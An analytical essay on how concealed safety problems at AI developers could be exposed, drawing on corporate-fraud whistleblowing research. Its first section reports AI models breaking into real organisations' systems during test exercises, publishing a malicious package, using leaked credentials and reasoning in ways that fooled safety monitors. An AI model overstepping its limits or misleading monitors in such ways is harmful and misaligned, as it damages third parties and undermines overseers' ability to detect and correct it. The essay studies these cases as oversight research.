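# How Concealed Safety Problems at AI Developers Would Most Likely Come to Light

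## What an AI developer could conceal and what exposure requires

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models before anyone else can, keep the records of those tests, and largely decide which results the public sees. A concealed safety problem is a danger that people inside such a company know about and the public does not. It may be a hidden model behaviour, meaning a harmful tendency that the developer has not made public. It may also be an undisclosed incident, meaning a security breach, a loss of control over a model or a broken safety commitment that the developer has not reported.

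Much of what outsiders know about a model's dangers comes from its system card, the document in which the developer reports test results and known risks. One example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company called its most capable model to date. Even a detailed card contains only what the developer found and chose to publish, and many omit safety information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 model cards (an older name for this kind of document) and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. It also found OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents unusually detailed on safety, so the figure for the whole sample probably understates how much those two disclose.

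Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before or without public release. Staff use such models to write code, generate training data and research the next generation of models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) noted that companies sometimes used models internally for long periods before releasing them, and might have strong reasons to keep future ones internal permanently. By November 2026 employees were openly debating whether to do this. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen sources described unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI that were far more powerful than anything on sale.

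A model can do harm even if it never goes on sale. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, made a similar point in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Two outside researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that developers had left internal safeguards undeployed many times.

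Outsiders see little of developers' internal deployments. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and to send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to describe how they use their models. Neither text specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments.

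### Knowing and not noticing

From outside, a developer that is concealing a safety problem looks the same as one that has never noticed it. But if staff know about the problem, one of them can disclose it. Otherwise, someone has to discover it first, and the developer may hold all the records needed to do that.

Anthropic has documented safety incidents that it failed to notice when they happened. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during hacking exercises that should have had no internet connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that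 built the exercises, had known that the machines were online. In August, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic acknowledged in a follow-up assessment that the record of it had gone unread for about seven months.

Many real cases probably fall between knowledge and ignorance. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, two OpenAI employees e-mailed top executives months before the company's models escaped from testing. They worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. So the executives knew of a weakness, but not of the harm it would lead to. Ignorance can become concealment within a day, if someone inside finds the problem and the company decides to say nothing. Anthropic published its first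 three incidents six days after finding them.

### Four test cases

Whether a problem comes out depends heavily on where the evidence of it lies. Four test cases separate the main possibilities.

1. A harmful tendency in a released model. Suppose that a model explains away signs that it is acting on real systems whenever stopping would mean failing its task. Anthropic found this tendency, which it calls biased reasoning, in Claude Mythos 5. If the model is on sale, anyone with an account can try to provoke the behaviour.
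2. The same tendency in a model used only inside the company. One of the July incidents involved an internal research model that Anthropic did not plan to release, and its reasoning showed a similar bias. Outsiders had nothing to test. All the evidence lay in the company's logs and in what its staff had seen.
3. An incident that reached an outside party's systems or users. The Claude break-ins belong here. The victim holds part of the evidence, whether or not it has looked.
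4. An incident or a broken safety commitment that stayed inside. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses one such event. A model's chain of thought is the written reasoning that monitors read for signs of trouble, and rewarding or punishing it in training can teach a model to disguise it. Anthropic did this by accident in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview, at least the second error of the kind. Nobody outside the company had a system on which the mistake could leave a mark.

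Broken commitments belong in case 4 only when the promise concerned something outsiders cannot check. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its pledges when it was late with a safety report on its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Anyone can see that a promised document is missing, but outsiders cannot see that a developer skipped a promised test before an internal deployment.

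### The five requirements

Any of these problems can become public only if five conditions are met. The problem must leave a trace, such as a transcript, an e-mail or a behaviour that someone can reproduce. Somebody must have access to that trace. That person must also recognise what it means, have a motive to speak that outweighs their reasons to stay silent, and be able to prove the problem to people who were not there.

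Because all five are necessary, moderate odds on each mean poor odds overall. If each had an 80% probability, independently of the others, all five would hold in about 33% of cases (0.8^5). These numbers are only an illustration, and the independence is unrealistic because a person who grasps how serious a problem is will usually also feel more pressure to report it. The five also need not all come from one person, since an employee may bring the documents and a journalist the means of checking them.

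The Claude Mythos 5 break-in, an instance of case 3, shows that some requirements for exposure can be met more fully than others. The break-in left many traces. Anthropic had stored the transcript, and the model had published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their tools. The package stayed up for roughly an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model then used the company's leaked credentials to get further into its infrastructure.

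Access was not an obstacle either. Anthropic and Irregular could have read the transcripts or network logs at any time, and the security company could have inspected its own systems.

All sides failed to recognise what had happened. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically, but the two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, but took longer to understand them. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, reasoning that the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. It withdrew that reading in the later assessment, after concluding that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic also tested new automated monitors on the old transcripts. They would have missed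 the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's stated reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

The volume of incidents makes serious problems even harder to recognise. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic model behaviour, many of them not public. Some came from tests in which staff were trying to make the models misbehave, and most are not known to have caused real-world harm. The total is therefore a poor count of concealed problems, but it gives an idea of how many incidents a serious problem could be lost among.

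Anthropic's motive came from outside the company. It began its search because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and once it had notified the victims, it could hardly have counted on them to stay silent. Proof was easy because Anthropic was reporting on itself. It also published the Mythos 5 transcript and gave METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate. A victim acting alone would have found it much harder to trace an anonymous intrusion back to a test at an AI company.

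If the same model had attacked only Anthropic's machines, the event would be an instance of case 4. PyPI and the security company would not be involved, so the trace, the access and the recognition would all have to come from employees or from outsiders the developer had let in. Those outsiders may not be free to look around. Cotra (2026) writes in *Total research transparency would be nice* that when METR, where she works, sent developers a questionnaire about loss-of-control risk, each question needed an obvious link to that risk, which left no room "to discover unknown unknowns".

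Proof also becomes harder in case 4. The two OpenAI employees' warnings carried weight partly because The New York Times had seen the e-mails. Without documents, an accuser could at least try to show that the company's public statements were false, but those statements are often too vague for that. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' current claims about loss-of-control risk are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove cleanly.

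### Safety research that developers do not publish

Developers already keep some of their safety research private. The fullest account, the essay *On closed-door AI safety research*, collects statements from current and former staff of three companies. Those from OpenAI conflict. Calvin French-Owen wrote in a memoir of his time there that most of the safety work went unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, said that most of its research on existential risk was published, though he allowed that colleagues might feel more pressure than he did. Steven Adler, a former employee, recalled pushback on several projects that drew attention to such risks. A former policy researcher said it was much harder to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. That difficulty is most relevant to hidden model behaviours, since a newly found dangerous tendency usually has no known solution.

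Google DeepMind tightened its publication rules in 2025. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from seven current and former scientists, that described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy before publication. The essay adds that the same report described a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and caution about results that might make the company's Gemini models look worse than their rivals. Two researchers at Anthropic described wide freedom to publish, even at some commercial cost, but said that not everything is published.

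Other evidence is less directly relevant. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* repeats a WIRED report that OpenAI had become guarded about negative findings and that at least two employees had left over it, but the findings concerned jobs and the economy. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) recounts allegations that Meta deleted and edited evidence of harm from its own studies. It adds that scientists in the technology industry generally work under extensive non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) likewise describes companies as increasingly keeping research findings internal.

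All this is based on a fairly small number of personal accounts, several of them second-hand, and none of these works measures how much research went unpublished. Developers also have many innocent reasons for not publishing. Writing up research takes time that teams under pressure do not have, and small engineering fixes may not seem worth a paper. Details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would help people who want to misuse it, and some safety methods would help competitors build more capable models. Researchers also worry that published descriptions of AI misbehaviour will end up in training data and encourage the behaviour in later models, or that an early result will cause a false alarm. The essay's writer suspects that some research is withheld for commercial advantage but thinks benign reasons likely explain most unpublished work.

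An unpublished finding is therefore weak evidence of concealment. But routine confidentiality does make real concealment somewhat easier. Many results go unpublished, so an employee who sees this happen to a worrying one may not suspect anything. If she does, a non-disclosure agreement makes it riskier for her to speak.

### Why fraud is the comparison

Nobody has yet measured how often AI developers' concealed problems come to light. Product safety cases can show how a particular secret came out, but not how many similar ones never did. General Motors, for example, knew of a weak ignition switch that could shut off a moving car's engine and disable its airbags. It recalled the 2.5 million vehicles ten years later and paid compensation for 124 deaths.

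Researchers have tried to answer that second question for corporate fraud by recording who first exposed frauds and estimating how many stay hidden and for how long. Corporate fraud resembles a concealed safety problem at an AI developer in the ways that matter most here: insiders conceal the wrongdoing, the company holds the records, and auditors, regulators, employees and journalists each see only part of what happened.

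Exposure should be rarer and slower than for fraud, above all in cases 2 and 4. Fraud is illegal, but a developer may break no law by keeping quiet about a dangerous tendency. False accounts must also eventually match the cash in the bank, while a tendency that appears only in rare circumstances may go unseen for years. Accountants have agreed standards for what counts as a misstatement, whereas Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Case 1 is the exception, because millions of strangers can test a released model but could not inspect a company's ledger.

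## Who exposes corporate fraud

In the standard study of this question, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first brought to light each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They call that person or organization the whistleblower, even when it is a newspaper or a government agency. Excluding frauds that companies revealed themselves, no type of actor accounted for more than 17% of cases, and the people whose job was to catch fraud did rather badly.

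### Choosing the cases

Dyck and colleagues started from 2,171 class actions in which shareholders accused a company of misleading them. American law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so a fraud big enough to matter to investors is very unlikely to surface without prompting one. But many of the suits have no merit, and the researchers filtered the list mainly to remove those.

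The researchers kept only alleged frauds that ended after a 1995 law had made weak suits harder to bring, and only domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, which are rich enough to be worth suing. That left 501 cases. They then dropped suits that judges had dismissed, settlements below $3 million (the threshold earlier research had used to separate nuisance suits from serious ones) and some special types of case, such as those in which management had not initiated the fraud. After reading the remaining 230 cases, they removed 14 in which management could not have known the bad news when it made its optimistic statements.

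The 216 cases are only alleged frauds. All the defendants settled before a verdict, almost always without admitting wrongdoing, because directors' insurance does not pay out if a court finds fraud. Some may have been grossly negligent or even honestly mistaken. Dyck and colleagues accept this because they want to know how very bad conduct comes to light, not what anyone intended.

In 43% of these frauds the company never restated its accounts, and the usual complaint was that it had withheld information investors needed. The case summaries in the paper's *Internet Appendix* (2010) show that a few of these cases concerned safety or faulty products. Maintenance workers at America West Airlines sent an unusually large number of complaints to the aviation regulator's safety hotline while the airline was describing the extra inspections it faced as routine. An employee of GTech, which supplied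 terminals for the British lottery, told the lottery about a computer fault that had caused errors in tens of thousands of prizes. The company had known about the fault since at least 1998. These cases are the closest in the sample to a concealed safety problem, but there are too few to analyse separately.

### Finding the first actor

For each case, Dyck and colleagues read about 800 news articles, from three months before the alleged fraud began until the lawsuit settled. They wanted to find what first led to the exposure, which is often not what people remember. For Enron, they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, which published an article in autumn 2000 questioning whether the profits of companies like Enron were a product of their accounting method. James Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), later told Congress that his interest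 in Enron began when a friend mentioned the article. The press made Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, famous as the Enron whistleblower, but the researchers think people like her add inside detail to a scandal that is already coming out.

The study credited a newspaper with exposing a fraud only if its story attributed the information to nobody else, named or unnamed. When The New York Times reported in 2002 on a sham energy deal between Allegheny Energy's trading unit and Enron, its sources were executives, so the study credited employees instead.

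A law student and at least one of the three professors coded each case independently. A year later the professors recoded every case without looking at their earlier answers. They also marked 112 cases in which the evidence was especially clear, and the proportions in that subset were almost the same as in the full set. Stock prices fell by about 20% on average in the two days around the dates they had picked, which suggests that the market learned something new on those dates.

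Dyck and colleagues could not rule out that employees had secretly tipped off some of the journalists, analysts and regulators who got the credit. The figure for employees is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

Short sellers were also hard to identify. They want bad news to spread but have good reasons to hide their role, since the company may sue them or cut them off from information. Dyck and colleagues therefore looked at how many of a company's shares investors had sold short. They reassigned a case to short sellers if the average over the three months before the exposure was more than three standard deviations above its level in the previous year. This raised the number of cases credited to short sellers from 5 to 22.

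That adjustment is open to doubt, because heavy short selling shows that somebody expected bad news, not that they revealed it. For example, a San Francisco Chronicle columnist found an accounting irregularity in the filings of the technology company 3Com and wrote about it, but the adjustment still attributed the case to short sellers. Ten of the 17 reassigned cases had originally counted as disclosures by the company.

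### The distribution

Companies' own management or boards revealed 64 of the 216 frauds, or about 30%. The percentages in the table are shares of the other 152. The last column weights each case by the fines and settlements that followed, with the largest amounts capped so that Enron and a few others do not dominate the results.

| Who first exposed the fraud | Cases | Share of cases | Share weighted by size |
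|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators, other government agencies and self-regulatory bodies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients and competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
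| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Earlier drafts of the paper have somewhat different numbers. The one from 2007, for instance, credits employees with 19%.

Employees' share falls from 17% to 12% when all 216 frauds are counted. The 30% share for companies themselves also depends on which companies are studied. The company was the source in 49% to 58% of cases in samples drawn from restated accounts, and in 71% of cases in a sample drawn from SEC enforcement. Those samples contain much smaller firms. Dyck and colleagues think that large companies attract more outside scrutiny, and that fuller press coverage of them also makes it easier to see who pressured a board to disclose a fraud.

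The great majority of companies that confessed to fraud did so when management changed or a financial crisis forced a restructuring, so conscience alone was seldom the reason. New managers have little reason to protect their predecessors' secrets, and a company that has run out of money can no longer hide the shortfall.

Auditors and the SEC together exposed 26 of the 152 cases, as many as employees did. Before this study, legal scholars tended to expect auditors and the SEC to catch fraud, because the law gives them the task. Law firms were the first to expose fraud in only five cases, though others had expected class-action lawyers to find it because they earn a share of any settlement. Shareholders also exposed five cases, and banks and other lenders exposed none, though a third school had expected investors and those who work for them to keep watch because investors' own money is at stake.

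The media are the only group whose share of the cases changes much with the size of the fraud. The median fraud journalists exposed led to $145.5 million in fines and settlements, compared with $34 million across all 152 cases, and the companies were also far larger. A journalist gains little from revealing an accounting irregularity at a firm readers have never heard of.

### Access, money and careers

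Dyck and colleagues also tried to measure why some kinds of actor expose more frauds than others. They treated each case as a contest among the ten types in the table and fitted a conditional logit model. In such a model, the probability that type j is the one to expose case i is

P(i, j) = exp(β · x(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(β · x(i, k))

Here x(i, j) records whether exposing the fraud could earn that type of actor money, whether it could advance a career, and whether the actor had to work from outside the company. The weights β come from the data.

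A financial reward raised the probability that someone would be the one to expose the fraud by 23 percentage points, and a possible career benefit raised it by 11.5 points. Lacking inside access lowered it by 15 points. When the researchers weighted cases by size, the effect of access became statistically indistinguishable from zero, while financial rewards and career benefits still mattered. They conclude that the difficulty of finding information helps keep ordinary frauds hidden but not very large ones, because a large enough reward makes the search worthwhile.

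Employees, analysts and industry regulators often learn relevant facts through their ordinary work, whereas the SEC has to search thousands of companies for the few that are lying. This helps to explain why agencies with no mandate over investor fraud, such as the aviation regulator, exposed twice as many cases as the SEC.

The model is weaker evidence than its precise numbers make it seem. It compares only ten types of actor, and the researchers decided which incentives each type had. They counted only short sellers and health care employees as having a financial reward. Most of the short sellers' cases came from the reassignment described above, so the estimated effect of money depends heavily on that reassignment.

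### When employees can earn a reward

Health care provides a better test of whether money leads employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who reveals a fraud against the government can sue on its behalf, in what is called a qui tam suit, and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Health care companies get much of their revenue by billing the government, so their employees can often use the law, while most other employees cannot.

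Employees exposed 7 of the 17 health care frauds (41%) and 19 of the 135 in other industries (14%). The difference is statistically significant at the 1% level. But with only 17 health care cases, the true rate in that industry could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 65%.

Dyck and colleagues checked several other explanations for the health care effect. Health care had a smaller share of worthless suits than other industries (37% against 58%), whereas it should have had a larger share if rewards merely encouraged false accusations. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to speak up, which counts against the idea that people in sensitive industries have stronger consciences. Flatter companies, where staff can see more of what executives do, had more employee whistleblowers, but allowing for that did not shrink the health care effect.

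Three settled qui tam suits in the sample paid $35 million, $35 million and $70 million, though some took five or ten years. Without a qui tam law, inside information is hard to sell. Ted Beatty, a management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, offered what he knew to a short seller, a class-action lawyer, a newspaper and the government. He got only a small consulting contract from the lawyer.

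### What happened to the people who spoke

Dyck and colleagues believe that few frauds can happen without several employees knowing about them, and often helping. If that is right, people inside most of these companies knew and stayed silent until somebody else exposed the fraud. Employees expose more frauds than any other group because so many of them know, even though any one of them is unlikely to talk.

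Employees have good reason not to expose fraud. In 37% of the cases that employees exposed, the person stayed anonymous. In 82% (14 of 17) of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing significant responsibilities. Many also said they had to change industry, and often move to another town. Dyck and colleagues therefore find it surprising "that some talk at all". Besides money, the most common motive they could identify was fear of legal liability, which seemed relevant in 35% of the named cases. Some of the other named employees wanted revenge or were in a dispute over working conditions.

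The 82% figure rests largely on the employees' own accounts, and the study did not compare them with colleagues who kept quiet, many of whom presumably also lost their jobs when the company got into trouble. Some of the employees who spoke up were accomplices, such as Weston Smith, a HealthSouth vice president who received a 27-month prison sentence. In several cases, it is unclear whether employees were fired for speaking up or spoke up because they had been fired. On the other hand, people who expected the harshest treatment probably never came forward, which would make the figure too low.

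Auditors also had little to gain from exposing fraud. Half of the 16 that did so lost the client within the year or shortly afterwards, compared with about 15% of auditors at companies where somebody else exposed the fraud. The normal rate among all large companies was 5%. The auditors that exposed fraud did not win significantly more new business either.

Dyck and colleagues interpret this as a penalty for honesty, and in part it surely is, because the company nearly always initiated the change of auditor. But sometimes the company was already replacing the auditor, as Amerco, a truck-rental group, was when PricewaterhouseCoopers forced it to correct two years of earnings. An auditor that has already lost a client has little to lose by being strict. A new auditor can also be strict more easily because it has no past approvals to defend. PricewaterhouseCoopers exposed accounting problems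 at the mortgage company Freddie Mac soon after taking over from Arthur Andersen, the auditor that collapsed after the Enron scandal.

Some employees earned large qui tam rewards, but journalists were the only group whose careers seemed to benefit from exposing fraud. Dyck and colleagues compared 17 journalists who had exposed a fraud with 154 others in similar posts at the same publications. Three years later, similar shares of the two groups had moved up (24% against 22%), but only 6% of those who had exposed a fraud had moved down, against 26% of the others. Almost all the newspaper cases appeared in The New York Times or the Wall Street Journal, which can withstand the loss of an advertiser.

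Reputation mattered for analysts as well. Half of the analysts who exposed a fraud were already on the profession's annual list of stars, compared with about 10% of the others covering the same companies. Exposing a fraud did not make analysts more likely to be promoted. It was associated with a somewhat lower chance of dropping off the list within two years, but this result comes from a sample of only 34 analysts.

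### What changed after 2002

After Enron and WorldCom collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The act moved the power to hire and fire auditors from management to independent directors, stopped audit firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited, and increased the SEC's budget. It also required companies to set up confidential channels for employees' complaints and protected them more strongly from dismissal for complaining.

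Dyck and colleagues compared 114 frauds that ended before the Act with 38 that ended after it. The share exposed by auditors rose from 6% to 24%, and the share exposed by the SEC rose from 5% to 10%. The share exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%, so they found no sign that the new protections had worked. They suggest that keeping one's job helps little if colleagues shun the whistleblower, promotions stop, or the company goes bankrupt.

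Only the auditors' increase is well supported. The SEC's increase rests on four cases after the Act and is not statistically significant. The employees' share fell largely because the auditors' share rose, and the shares must add up to 100%. Among frauds not exposed by auditors, employees exposed 20% before the Act and 17% after it, and their share rose when weighted by size. Employees exposed only five frauds after 2002, too few to detect a moderate benefit or harm from the protections.

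The rise for auditors suggests that a watchdog can improve quickly when its incentives change, but too much happened at once to tell which change was responsible. Besides the new law, auditors had a new professional standard on fraud, and they had just seen Arthur Andersen collapse.

### Fraud against the employer

Tips from employees look much more important in a larger and more recent survey. For *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asked fraud examiners it had certified to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. It received 2,402 usable answers from 143 countries and territories.

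Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds. Internal audit came next with 15%, followed by routine management review with 13%, while external auditors found only about 2%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips. Another 34% came from outsiders, mostly customers (21%) and suppliers (11%), and 14% were anonymous. These shares of tips add up to slightly more than 100%, apparently because an examiner could name more than one source. Together, the figures imply that employse tips uncovered roughly 24% of all the cases and tips from outsiders roughly 15%.

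Most of these cases involve a different offence, however. To qualify, a case had to involve someone defrauding the organisation they worked for. About 90% included theft or misuse of the employer's assets, for example through false invoices. Only 6% included false financial statements, the main kind of fraud that Dyck and colleagues studied. Owners or executives committed the fraud in about 16% of cases.

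This changes how much a person risks by giving a tip. An employee who reports a thieving colleague is usually telling the company something it wants to know, and many of these employees told their direct supervisor. In Dyck and colleagues' cases, management itself had committed the wrongdoing, so an employee who wanted to stop it had to go over the heads of the people who controlled their career, and often outside the company. The 17% is therefore a much better starting point than the 55% for secrets that a company's leaders want to keep, before any adjustment for how AI developers differ.

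The low figure for external auditors probably has a similar explanation. Their job is to check a company's accounts, and half of the frauds in the survey cost $104,000 or less, too little to distort the accounts of a large company.

Most of these discoveries also stayed private. ACFE found that, once the fraud came to light, the organisation alerted management in 64% of cases and law enforcement in 27%, but the media in only 1%. Among organisations that chose not to refer a case to law enforcement, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason.

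## How much fraud stays hidden, and for how long

All 216 of those frauds came out, so they cannot show how many others stayed hidden. Estimating that requires a group of companies in which almost every fraud came to light, and the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen nearly provided one. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used it to estimate that about one third of all frauds at large US companies are caught.

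### The Arthur Andersen experiment

Andersen audited Enron and roughly a fifth of large listed US companies. When investigators began examining Enron's accounts in autumn 2001, Andersen's other clients came under suspicion too. They had to find new auditors, who were afraid of missing another Enron. Short sellers and journalists also had good reason to search these companies for another scandal.

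Dyck and colleagues compared 353 companies that Andersen had audited in 2001 with 2,404 others, all with more than $750 million in assets. In each group they counted the frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's collapse, so it cannot have discouraged managers from starting these frauds.

The researchers assumed that fraud had been equally common in both groups before the collapse, and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. If both assumptions hold, the rate of exposed fraud among the former clients is the true rate of fraud among the other companies. Dividing the other companies' rate of exposed fraud by that true rate gives the share of fraud that ordinary scrutiny exposes.

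They did this for four overlapping kinds of misconduct. The paper gives totals and ratios, which imply the counts in this table.

| Type of misconduct | Former Andersen clients (353) | Other companies (2,404) | Detection likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors detected | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Restated accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
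| Securities fraud class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

For their best estimate, Dyck and colleagues pooled auditor-detected frauds with restatements, because a suspicious new auditor is most likely to find those two kinds of problems. That estimate was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45). Pooling all four kinds gives 0.38.

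They regard these figures as upper bounds because even intense scrutiny probably missed some frauds at the former Andersen clients. If it found only three quarters of the frauds there, the best estimate would fall from 0.33 to 0.25.

The problem is worse for the class actions, many of which accuse a company of leaving something out rather than of falsifying its accounts. Shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's, for example, because it had not told them that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. A new auditor could easily miss such an omission, so the 0.47 for class actions is probably well above the true figure. A concealed safety problem is also an omission, so the experiment is least informative about the kind of fraud that resembles a concealed safety problem.

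### From caught fraud to all fraud

The detection likelihood makes it possible to estimate how common fraud is, using the definition of conditional probability:

Pr(fraud) = Pr(fraud and caught) / Pr(caught given fraud)

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing 3.39% by 0.332, the unrounded best estimate of the share of frauds that come to light, gives a total of 10.2% of companies, with a confidence interval of 7% to 14%. Out of 1,000 large companies, about 102 were committing securities fraud in a typical year, of which about 34 would eventually be caught and 68 would not.

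The same calculation for restatements implies that 41% of large companies were misreporting their accounts in an average year. Dyck and colleagues warn against reading this figure as a rate of severe misconduct, because they could not filter out inconsequential errors.

Studies that used other methods mostly found somewhat more fraud. In those that Dyck and colleagues review, the share of companies involved is usually between 10% and 18%. The outlier is Anastasia Zakolyukina's statistical model, in which 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and only 6% of the manipulation is detected. Her definition also includes much milder behaviour, which probably explains part of the gap. Estimates of how likely misconduct is to be detected mean little unless they specify how serious it must be to count.

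### How well the assumptions hold

Dyck and colleagues checked whether Andersen's clients were more dishonest to begin with by comparing the two groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, including two scores that predict manipulation from a company's financial statements. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They did have more restatements (16.4% of companies against 13.7%), but the difference could be due to chance. If it was real, some of the later gap in restatements came from worse conduct rather than closer scrutiny, and the estimate from restatements should be about 0.40 instead of 0.34.

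The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. If Andersen's clients had been more prone to fraud, they should still have been caught more often. The ratios were 0.98 for SEC enforcement, 1.12 for restatements and 0.63 for class actions, and none differed significantly from 1. These results also count against the idea that the scrutiny only exposed frauds a little earlier than usual, because the other companies should then have caught up after 2003, and they did not clearly do so. The class actions are weaker evidence, because 53 cases are too few to distinguish 0.63 from either 1 or the original 0.47.

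Andersen also had an unusual mix of clients, with about twice the usual share of utilities and relatively few banks. Leaving out one industry at a time has little effect on most of the estimates, but leaving out communications and transport companies raises the figure for auditor-detected fraud from 0.29 to 0.59. The published numbers imply that four of the seven Andersen cases behind the 0.29 came from that sector. The figure for restatements barely changes, so the best estimate of 0.33 depends mainly on restatements, which need not involve fraud.

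Other errors could make the estimated likelihood of detection too high or too low. The Enron and WorldCom scandals put auditors and regulators on alert, so even the comparison companies were probably watched more closely than usual. About a quarter of Andersen's clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to another firm and may have been reluctant to reopen old decisions. Both would make the estimate too high. But nervous new auditors may also have demanded corrections they would normally have let pass, which would make it too low.

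One third is still a reasonable central estimate for accounting fraud. For omissions such as Sotheby's, the figure is more likely to be lower than higher.

### How long detected frauds last

The detection lag is the time from the start of a problem to its exposure. In the ACFE survey of fraud examiners, the median lag was 12 months for all frauds against employers and 24 months for false financial statements. Frauds by more senior people lasted longer, with a median of 8 months for ordinary employees, 14 months for managers, and 23 months for owners or executives.

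Lags also varied with how the fraud came to light. The median was 6 months when surveillance or monitoring caught it, 12 months when a tip did, 18 months when an external auditor did, and 24 months when the police informed the organisation. The median was 11 months at organisations with a hotline or another formal reporting channel and 17 months at those without one.

These differences do not prove that monitoring or hotlines speed up detection. Organisations with them probably differ in other ways, and the police are more likely to come across large frauds, which tend to be old. The differences by rank are easier to explain, since an executive can overrule the people who are supposed to check the books. For a secret kept by a company's leaders, 23 or 24 months is therefore a better starting estimate than 12.

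Large listed companies show similar lags. The 241 securities frauds behind the 3.39% figure lasted about 1.9 years on average (464 company-years in total), and the 122 SEC enforcement cases averaged about 3.0 years. Some of these frauds probably began before the study period or continued after it, so the true averages may be a little longer.

### Two concealed product defects

Fraud examiners rarely deal with dangerous products, and two of the best-documented safety cases took far longer to come out.

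Volkswagen began designing a diesel engine for the US market in 2006. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers could not design one that met the limits on nitrogen oxides and would attract enough buyers. So they wrote software that recognised the official laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of them in the US, starting with the 2009 model year.

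Two official testing programmes missed Volkswagen's cheating because the software in its cars could recognise a standard test. In *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, Yacobucci (2015) explains that manufacturers had to test their own cars after sale, and that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested a few dozen more each year.

The people who exposed Volkswagen were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know whether diesel cars could be clean in real driving. It commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three cars on the road and in the laboratory, which they did from March to May 2013, according to a timeline from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). Some of the Volkswagens' emissions were 5 to 35 times the legal limit. The ICCT published the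 results in 2014 and informed the regulators.

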